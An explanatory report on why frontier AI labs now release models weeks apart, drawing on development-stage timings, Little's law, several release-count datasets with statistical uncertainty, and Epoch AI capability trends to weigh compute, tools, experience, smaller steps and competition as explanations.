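# Why AI labs release models at shorter intervals: compute spending, engineering tools and organisational learning

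## How a frontier model reaches release, and what could make releases more frequent

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI models are at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main products are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and other data that can answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Each lab regularly replaces its flagship, the most capable general model it has at the time. In 2026 the leading labs release major models weeks apart, down from months apart in 2023.

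Three main explanations could account for the shorter intervals between releases. Labs have much more money and computing power than they had in 2023. Their engineers have better tools, including AI models that write code. Their staff have also built many models and may have learned something from each. Two rival explanations don't require labs to have become better at building models. Each release may be a smaller step than it used to be, or competition may push labs to launch sooner. Each of these five factors affects a different part of the work that goes into a model.

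### The stages of making a model

Frontier labs publish few details of their schedules. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has published more about its open project Olmo 3, as has the AI company Hugging Face about SmolLM3. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and SmolLM3 has 3 billion. Both are far smaller than a flagship model, so their timings are only a rough guide to schedules at OpenAI or Anthropic. Real work is also less orderly than a list of stages. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, sorts what lab researchers do into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and much of that recurs at every stage.

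Work on a new model starts with small experiments. Researchers take a design that already works, change one thing, train a small model and compare its scores with the original's. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes more than a hundred such tests for SmolLM3. In the standard test, a one-billion-parameter model was trained for a day and a half on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Teams run these tests because intuition is unreliable. For example, adding scientific papers to the training data can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent material. Researchers can safely drop an idea that fails in a small model, but one that works needs a longer test because the gain may vanish at full size.

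All this uses a lot of computing. Experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took 161,280 GPU-hours, against 276,480 for the main pretraining run. Larger companies also do much of their computing outside the main run. R&D compute is the computing a lab uses for experiments, data generation and training, but not for serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training run, which produces the released model, took only a minority of R&D compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, artificially generated training data and models the companies never released.

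The lab also has to prepare its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developers collected about nine trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned text, removed duplicates with new software they had written, and chose a mix of about six trillion. They also extracted text from millions of academic PDFs. Hugging Face considers the choice of data by far the most influential part of training, apart from how fast a team works. Much of the cost is staff time, because people have to find sources, write filters and decide which mixtures to test.

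The next step is pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. It occupies many chips for weeks or months but needs few people. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a 2024 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, pretraining then used tens of thousands of chips, often for months. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, including restarts after crashes.

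Post-training turns the pretrained model, or base model, into a useful one. The lab trains it on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3. The team ran the steps several times with different settings, because there is little theory to guide the choice. It also lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to an unstable cluster. Amodei likewise called post-training "less of an exact science" and said it was taking up a growing share of the work.

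The 56 days of training and evaluation don't include the earlier research. Ettinger and colleagues had already worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and then quickly applied it to the larger one. After the release, they continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1. This was a point release, an update to an existing model line. Labs usually make point releases by further training an existing base model, without repeating pretraining.

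Before release, the lab tests what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Testing mostly takes calendar time and specialists' work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes policies under which labs test during training, before release and afterwards, and commit to hold a model back if it develops dangerous abilities before the safeguards are ready. The amount of testing depends on the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists planned increases in model size among the factors that affect when a lab needs to test, and discusses how to identify the training runs that need a fuller evaluation. Testing may therefore take less time for a minor update than for a much larger new model.

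Outside testers often have little time to evaluate a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles published figures on test lengths, which miclchen collected with an AI model and spot-checked. METR spent three weeks evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most types of serious risk. Labs do not disclose how long many outside tests last, so the known cases may not be typical.

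Finally, the lab has to decide to release the model, and engineers have to get it running reliably for customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists whether to scale, pause or deploy a system among the decisions that people still make there. The decision to release costs almost nothing, but it can delay a finished model by months. Labs also decide when to start pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

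### Release interval and development time

A model's development time runs from the start of work on it to its release. The release interval is the number of days between one lab's successive major releases. The interval can be much shorter than the development time, just as a car factory can finish a car every minute although each car spends hours on the line.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the two. John Little published a proof in 1961, and Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, reviews its later uses. The law is

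L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time each item spends inside. In a stable system items leave as fast as they arrive, so λ is also the rate of output. Factory managers use the law in this form, with L as work in process, λ as throughput and W as lead time. For a lab it becomes:

releases per month = models in progress ÷ months per model

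Suppose a lab has an average of L models in progress over T months. That amounts to L × T "model-months" of development. If the lab releases N models in that period and each takes W months, the total is also N × W. Setting the two equal gives N/T = L/W, where N/T is the number of releases per month. Models that are half-finished at the start or end of the period make the calculation slightly wrong, but the textbook chapter *Little's Law* shows that such errors become proportionally smaller as the period gets longer.

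Release dates alone cannot show whether a lab is building models faster or working on more of them at once. A lab that needs six months per model and works on one at a time releases one every six months. If it runs three projects at once, each starting two months after the last, it releases one every two months, though each model still takes six months to build. A lab that works on one model at a time and needs only two months for each has the same release calendar.

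Labs can overlap projects because different stages use different people and machines. Amodei compared Anthropic's teams to runners in a relay race, each trying to improve its own leg. Suppose pretraining takes three months, post-training two and testing one, and the lab has one team and one set of chips for each. It can start a new model whenever the pretraining chips are free, so it releases one every three months even though each takes six. If it cuts testing to two weeks, each model comes out two weeks earlier, but the interval stays at three months because pretraining still takes that long. Enough chips for a second simultaneous pretraining run would cut the interval to two months, the time post-training takes.

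Point releases also shorten the average interval between releases. If a lab spends six months on a new model and then one month on each of two updates, it makes three releases in eight months. That averages one release about every two months and three weeks, even though building a new model from scratch still takes six months.

Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) explains that the law holds whatever the order of work and however much individual times vary, but only in a stable system. The frontier labs, however, have been growing fast. A lab that goes from one project to three has no extra releases until it finishes the first of the added projects, which in the example is months later. Extra spending in one year may therefore not increase releases until the next. Abandoned models also complicate the count, since they occupy staff and chips but are never released.

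### Five explanations

More money and compute could affect both parts of the formula. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and pretrain several models at once, which raises the number of models in progress. It can also, within limits, finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips. Experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning are affected most because they are the stages held up by chip availability.

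Better engineering tools save staff time. They include coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. They also include the harness, which is the software around a model or training process that runs tools, tests, experiments and evaluations. Such tools could shorten any stage in which people write code, look for faults or check results. They help much less with a pretraining run that is going well and only needs another month of computing. OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps, from designing an improvement to building it into a main training run, and notes that a failure at any step can delay the rest.

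Organisational learning is improvement that comes from an organisation's accumulated experience rather than from more inputs or newly bought tools. Hugging Face calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. Experience would help a team choose better experiments and have fewer failed runs. For example, the SmolLM3 team had to restart pretraining after a trillion tokens because of a fault that appeared only at full scale, and a team that has seen such a fault once should know to look for it. If so, frequent releases partly cause faster development as well as result from it.

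Labs could shorten the interval between releases by making each release a smaller step. A lab that once saved up a year of improvements for one large launch may now ship them in several parts, mostly as point releases that skip pretraining. If this were the only reason for shorter intervals, customers would get new version names more often, but the models would improve no faster than before.

Competition affects when a lab releases a model. If a rival's new model can draw customers away within weeks, a lab has reason to launch as soon as it can, with less time for polishing and testing. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei describes a race in which American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and calls a six-week delay very substantial. Earlier in the process, competition could also lead investors to pay for more chips or managers to split a large release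 into smaller ones.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The main difficulty in separating the effects of compute, tools and experience is that all three grew over the same years. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the same period, coding agents became part of researchers' daily work, and every lab that stayed in operation finished more models. Release intervals would therefore correlate well with any of the three. OpenAI's own figures have the same problem. Its number of experiments per active researcher rose along with the use of coding agents and reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI adds that its available compute had also grown significantly.

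The causes also reinforce one another. Coding agents run on chips, so a richer lab can run more agents. An automatic check written after a failed run is a tool, but engineers could write it only because of what they learned from the failure. Early releases bring in revenue that pays for the next cluster. Even a complete record of one lab's history might not show how much each cause contributed, because the causes were always present together.

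Better evidence comes from cases where one factor differs and the others are roughly the same. An experiment can give a coding agent to some engineers and not others. Two labs may have similar compute but different levels of experience. A lab may also lose access to its chips or agents for a few weeks while keeping its staff and their knowledge.

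## Counts of release dates: how far the intervals have fallen

Every count that goes back to 2023 shows that labs now release frontier models much more often than they did then. The counts differ on the size of the change and on whether it continued in 2026, mostly because they use different definitions of a release.

### The main counts

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases by seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The count starts on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, and ends on 16 July 2026. It includes text and reasoning models but not image or video models, and treats several models launched by one lab on the same day as one release. There were 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The average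 gap between one release and the next, from any of the seven labs, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

Each lab's release interval is much longer. Segreto puts Anthropic's average at 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's at 103, 52 and 35 over the same years. Anthropic's interval roughly halved twice, while OpenAI's halved once and then fell by a third. Google's interval grew in 2026.

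Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives a much broader count, listing 223 public language models that ten labs released between June 2018 and July 2026. Keenable, a search service, compiled the report automatically from an online tracker and warns that the extraction may contain errors. The list leaves out fine-tuned versions and research checkpoints, but its totals are so large that it must include many smaller models and updates. There were 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026.

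Keenable also applied a far stricter rule, counting only the 27 models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index. The five most recent gaps between these models averaged 147 days at the end of 2024 and 16 days at the end of 2025, but the average had risen to 28 days by July 2026.

The most recent count covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a chart that spread widely on the social network X in September. According to the chart, the two labs together released a model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The outlet itself counted eight Anthropic flagships and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days.

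Average days between releases under each rule:

| Count | What it covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Public language models, ten labs together | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to 31 July) |
| Segreto | Flagships, seven labs together | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to 16 July) |
| 新智元 | Flagships, OpenAI and Anthropic together | 73 | – | – | 18 (to 22 September) |
| Segreto | OpenAI alone | – | 103 | 52 | 35 (to 16 July) |
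| Segreto | Anthropic alone | – | 116 | 55 | 29 (to 16 July) |

The trend in 2026 is less clear than the table suggests. Segreto's figures imply that flagships came out nearly 80% more often in early 2026 than in 2025, while Keenable's imply a rise of only about 12%. These figures may differ because Keenable's list already included minor models in earlier years, so a lab that started to present its updates as flagships would add to Segreto's count but not to Keenable's. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, who used the model catalogue of a testing firm, found no upward trend in the major labs' monthly releases from November 2025 to August 2026. The pace was already high when that period began, so his data don't cover the earlier increase.

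### More labs or faster labs

The gap across the industry can shrink even if no lab speeds up. If labs release independently, their rates add:

1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + 1/g₃ + …

where G is the average gap across the industry and each g is one lab's average release interval. Three labs that each release a model every 60 days produce one every 20 days between them. If three more labs join at the same pace, the gap falls to 10 days, though every lab still takes 60.

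April 2026 illustrates this composition effect. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) lists eight flagships released between 12 and 30 April, about one every two and a half days, each from a different lab. The first week of September was similar. *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, says that Anthropic released models on the Tuesday, Meta and Google on the Wednesday and OpenAI on the Thursday.

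The choice of countries matters for the same reason. 新智元 found that ten Chinese developers released at least 28 flagship models while OpenAI and Anthropic released 14. Adding them cuts the average gap from 19 days to a little over 6.

The number of labs near the front has also grown. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several tests into one index of model ability. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two labs at a time led that index. By 17 July 2026, six labs had a model that scored above 50, and the best model scored 60.

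Segreto concludes that the fall in the industry-wide gap is "largely a composition effect". Composition does explain the gap's size, since no single lab comes close to releasing a flagship every 8 days, but it explains much less of the fall since 2024. Adding Segreto's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic gives one release every 55 days in 2024 and one every 16 days in 2026. Their combined release rate therefore rose by a factor of 3.4, compared with 3.6 for all seven labs. The 16 days is close to the 18 or 19 in the September counts. New entrants may explain much more of the rise among the other five labs, especially as Google slowed down in 2026.

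A similar effect can occur inside one lab. Anthropic's most capable models in early 2026 all belonged to its Opus line. In June it added Fable, a line of larger and more capable models, and it has since updated both lines. The table shows when each model became generally available. The dates of the earlier Opus models come from Neuron Makers' *The Frontier · The race to the present* (2026), and those of the later ones come from 新智元.

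| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model in either line | Days since the previous model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 42 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 | 57 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | 84 |
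| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 | 60 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 | 69 |

Anthropic released a model every 62 days on average from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, and every 38 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The Opus line hardly sped up, with its last two intervals averaging 59 days, so nearly all the change came from having a second line of models.

In terms of Little's law, this looks more like a lab with more models in progress than one that builds each model faster, though release dates alone aren't enough to tell. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days to 26 between the first and second halves of 2026, but the release dates do show that such a fall need not mean any one product is advancing more quickly.

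### What counts as a release

Two valid counts of the same lab's releases can differ severalfold. Keenable's list has 63 OpenAI releases since 2018. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, which counts only major frontier models and starts in 2023, has 11 by the second quarter of 2026.

Much of the difference comes from point releases. The intervals are longer if we count only OpenAI's main numbered generations. OpenAI opened limited access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 33 months later. Segreto gives this gap as 29 months, but that is the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. GPT-6 Astra followed 13 months later, on 3 September 2026. The interval between main generations has more than halved, but it is still over a year. OpenAI released at least five other models between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and those account for the intervals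 of a month or two in the other counts.

A version number is a weak guide to how much work went into a model, because the lab picks it, but people counting releases often have nothing better. A *visual reference for frontier large language models* on the forum LessWrong separates new models from updates mainly by how the developers describe and market them. A lab can therefore raise its count by changing how it names its models.

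Segreto attributes part of the latest halving to the switch from annual flagships to smaller, more frequent updates. He points out that a lab can make that switch only once, so a further halving would have to come from something else, such as faster training or automated research. Release dates do not show whether customers now get less improvement per release.

Counts also differ depending on whether they include specialised models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, on 5 February 2026, between the general models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's average interval from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is 52 days if that model is included and 65 days if it isn't.

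Labs also tend to launch models in families. Epoch AI's table of models lists two sizes of Meta's LLaMA separately, both dated 24 February 2023. Separate rows suit a table of test scores, but in a release count they would create an interval of zero days. Segreto's same-day rule removes these intervals but doesn't group families released in stages. OpenAI released three GPT-5.1 models on 12 November 2025 and two more a week later, and the small versions of GPT-5.4 came 12 days after the large one. A strict same-day rule would count each of these families as two releases.

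The choice between mean and median can matter too. The mean interval is the time from the first release to the last, divided by the number of intervals, so it doesn't depend on the dates in between. One long pause can dominate it. A lab with intervals of 30, 30, 30 and 300 days has a mean of 98 and a median of 30. For the leading labs, the mean and median are close because neither lab has had such a pause recently. OpenAI's five intervals from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, including the Codex model, were 97, 29, 56, 28 and 49 days, which gives a mean of 52 and a median of 49. Segreto's figures for the whole industry in 2026 are also close, with a mean of 8 days and a median of 7.

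Neither average accounts well for a lab that has stopped releasing models, because an unfinished interval has no length yet. Segreto reports that Meta had released no frontier language model in the fifteen months since Llama 4, in April 2025, a gap that an average of completed intervals would leave out. That report seems to be mistaken, though. Artificial Analysis was already listing a new Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, on 17 July 2026, the day after Segreto's count ends, and IT之家 reported version 1.3 in September.

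Wrong dates are fairly common in such lists. DemandSphere (2026), which runs a tracker of frontier models, corrected six release dates in one audit in April.

Later releases allow a rough update of the two leading labs' intervals. Anthropic released its Opus and Fable models 40 days apart on average from 5 February to 9 November 2026. Adding Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model released in February, and Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, cuts the average to 31 days. OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.3-Codex to the smaller GPT-6 models of 22 September came 46 days apart on average, counting GPT-5.6 as a single release. Adding GPT-6.1 Sol cuts that to 44 days at most, because the model was out by 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) included it in a new version of its index.

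By these stricter rules, each lab released a major model about every six weeks in 2026. Segreto's looser count gives averages of 29 and 35 days for the same labs. Both intervals are well below his 2024 averages of over three months. The size of the drop from 2025, when his averages were 52 and 55 days, depends much more on the counting rule.

### How much of the change could be chance

The numbers of flagships are small enough for luck to matter. Segreto's total doubled from 12 in 2024 to 24 in 2025. Suppose that releases arrive independently of one another at a steady underlying rate. Yearly totals will still vary by chance, in the pattern that statisticians call a Poisson distribution. A rough 95% range for the ratio between two yearly totals, a and b, comes from

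ln(b/a) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With totals of 12 and 24, the square root is 0.354 and the margin is 0.69, which happens to be the logarithm of 2. The range therefore runs from 2 ÷ 2 to 2 × 2, or from 1 to 4. On these numbers alone, the underlying rate might not have changed between 2024 and 2025, or it might have quadrupled.

A comparison over two years is more convincing. Segreto lists 12 releases in 2024 and 23 in the first 197 days of 2026. The daily rate was 3.6 times as high in 2026, with a range of about 1.8 to 7.2. Even the low end is a large increase, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole change.

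It could explain some of the disagreement about 2026. The same method gives a range of 1.0 to 3.1 for Segreto's increase from 2025 to 2026, and 0.8 to 1.6 for Keenable's. The ranges overlap, so a modest rise would fit both counts.

Estimates for single labs are much less certain because they rest on few releases. Anthropic's average interval of 116 days in 2024 reflects only about three releases, and its 29-day average in the first part of 2026 reflects about seven. If releases arrived at random, the estimated fourfold rise in their rate would have an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 15 times. That range is probably too wide, since a lab plans its launches and rarely puts out two flagships in a week, so its releases are more evenly spaced than random ones.

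Across the industry the problem is the reverse, because releases bunch together. Labs sometimes release models in response to one another, as with GPT-5.2, which 9to5Mac describes as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini. Holidays also affect many labs at the same time, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the September rush was partly due to people returning from their summer break. The catalogue behind LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* (2026), which includes many minor models, lists 36 releases in April, 13 in May and 59 in September. If bunching doubled the variance of Segreto's yearly totals, the range for the doubling between 2024 and 2025 would widen to a factor of between 0.75 and 5.3.

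Such wide ranges make forecasts from these trends of little use. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted in September that a new model would appear every day by early 2027. Segreto's extrapolation puts daily releases across the industry in 2029 or 2030, and at about 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI alone. Google would reach daily releases in 2029 if the extrapolation is based on its fastest year, but would never reach them if it is based on 2026.

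### Restricted and unreleased models

A public release date is the day a lab lets customers use a model, which may have existed for some time before then. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, 63 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass some risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

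Even Fable 5's release date is open to argument. It came out on 9 June, but on 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers. Access returned on 1 July. Someone counting releases could reasonably date the arrival of Mythos-class models to 7 April, 9 June or 1 July. The last two dates differ only because of the government order, which had nothing to do with how fast Anthropic builds models.

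OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presents a similar problem. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model went first to selected customers on 3 September, with broad availability to follow. The September counts use that date. A count that includes Astra on 3 September should also include Mythos Preview, since both were restricted launches. As more models are released in stages, the decision whether to count restricted launches will affect more of the data.

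Some models never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of Model 2, the more capable one, for work that included writing software and generating training data. Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

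Public counts therefore understate how many models a lab builds, and nobody outside the lab knows by how much. A constant gap between models built and models released would distort the trend little. But if a lab starts keeping more models for internal use, it could build models faster while its release interval stays the same or grows. A lab could also shorten its interval for a while by releasing models it would once have kept internal.

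## Capability tests and market data: whether labs ship smaller steps more often

Test scores, which show how much each release improved on the last, partly support the explanation that labs are shipping smaller steps more often. Models have improved about twice as fast since late 2024 as before, but the extra releases since then have mostly divided that progress into smaller steps.

### Several releases from one base model

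Because point releases reuse an existing base model, a lab pays for pretraining once and can then post-train many versions. It might release one version, spend two months collecting better reinforcement learning tasks, train again and release another.

Until 2024, labs could make only limited gains this way. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most large language models took about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and that a lab could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to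 $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total drops from $202 million to $22 million. These figures leave out the cost of experiments, which rose.

GPT-5 was an early product of this change. OpenAI had trained each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation with roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. But it very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 still performed much better on most tests.

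OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company, based partly on press estimates of its spending. If Epoch is right, competition influenced which model OpenAI built as well as when it launched.

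A release that reuses a base model can be a large step. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model of DeepSeek-V3. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the field's best score rose in the year after GPT-4.

Post-training's compute savings should also shrink with time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and each further update would then require a lot of compute too. Epoch AI expected such growth to last not much more than a year, and GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Updates that need little compute can therefore help explain why release intervals fell after 2024, but labs can't rely on them indefinitely.

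### Whether models are improving faster

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looks for a change of pace in four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.
- METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI uses its logarithm, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.
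- A mathematics index combines several mathematics benchmarks of different difficulty.
- A fourth index comes from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

The mathematics index uses a standard method from educational testing, called item response theory. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

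Switching to more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a lab's internal models improve by one point a month. If it releases every six months, its newest public model is on average three months old and three points behind its internal models. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. The public sees an extra gain of 2.5 points during the switch, although the internal models are still improving at the same rate.

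Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. In the first, it kept only models that, when released, beat every earlier model. In the second, it kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the third, it recorded the best available score on each day, so the line stays flat until the next record. In the fourth, it drew a straight line between consecutive records, so that more frequent releases would not in themselves look like faster progress.

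The researchers then fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added more data and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The broad result was the same for all four ways of preparing the data, so more frequent releases don't explain it.

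WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, possibly because its restrictions put it outside what labs were training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress in areas such as writing or legal advice may not have sped up as much.

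Epoch AI updated the trend in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with data from 1 September 2026. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This rules out the simplest version of the smaller-steps explanation, in which progress continued at the same rate after 2023 and labs only split it into more releases.

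A single straight line fits the best reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026, even though the leading labs' release intervals fell by roughly half or more over much the same period. If the labs had been producing equally large improvements more often, the line should have bent upwards.

The data also end before GPT-6 Astra. None of the models the update lists between 9 June and 13 August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, and by mid-August the trend line stood two points above Fable 5's score. That gap is well within the normal scatter, but it is no sign of a further acceleration.

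### Improvement per release

If a lab keeps pace with the trend, its average gain per release depends on how long it waits:

points per release = points per year × days between releases ÷ 365

A lab improving by 14 points a year gains about 3.8 points in 100 days and about 1.3 in 35 days. A lab that cuts its interval by two-thirds without improving any faster also cuts the size of each step by two-thirds.

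A typical step today may be no smaller than one in early 2024, before reasoning models, even though it is much smaller than one in early 2025. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, a release every 110 days added about 1.8 points. At 14 points a year, a lab adds the same amount every 47 days, which is close to the interval of about six weeks for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, based on strict counts.

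Individual models' scores show a similar pattern. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's data, gives the rise in each lab's best score over successive periods. It covers the main models and one large update that kept its old name, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It leaves out small models and OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions.

| Lab and period | Releases | Average days between releases | Rise in best score | Rise per release | Rise per year |
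|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 2 | 213 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5 (May 2024 to August 2025) | 4 | 113 | 21.2 | 5.3 | 17.2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2025 to July 2026) | 6 | 56 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2024 to February 2025) | 3 | 120 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 15.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 (February 2025 to February 2026) | 5 | 69 | 13.2 | 2.6 | 13.9 |
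| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 (February to July 2026) | 4 | 42 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 16.2 |

Anthropic's figures fit the smaller-steps explanation closely. Its release interval fell from 120 days to 42 while its yearly improvement stayed between about 14 and 16 points, so the gain per release fell by more than half. OpenAI's gain per release fell by two-thirds after GPT-5 because it released models twice as often and its yearly improvement slowed. However, OpenAI's first two releases after GPT-4 came at long intervals and brought only small gains.

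The exact numbers depend on which models are included. The middle OpenAI period leaves out GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, which scored well below the reasoning models OpenAI already offered. Including them lowers the average from 5.3 points to 3.5. Ending Anthropic's last period at Fable 5 raises its average from 1.9 points to 2.5. Neither change reverses the decline. A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether a point near 160 represents as much useful ability as a point near 130.

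Many single steps are also too small to measure reliably. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is about five points wide, and it scored only 2.2 points above GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can improve the software harness around an AI agent. The newest model clearly beat the oldest in all six comparisons, which covered releases over eight months, but not every release improved on the one before.

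Tunguz found a similar mix of large and small gains on Artificial Analysis's index. Between November 2025 and August 2026, gains of three to five points came about once a quarter, with smaller ones in between. A quarter is close to the labs' average release interval in 2024, so they may still be making large improvements about as often as before and now also releasing smaller ones between them.

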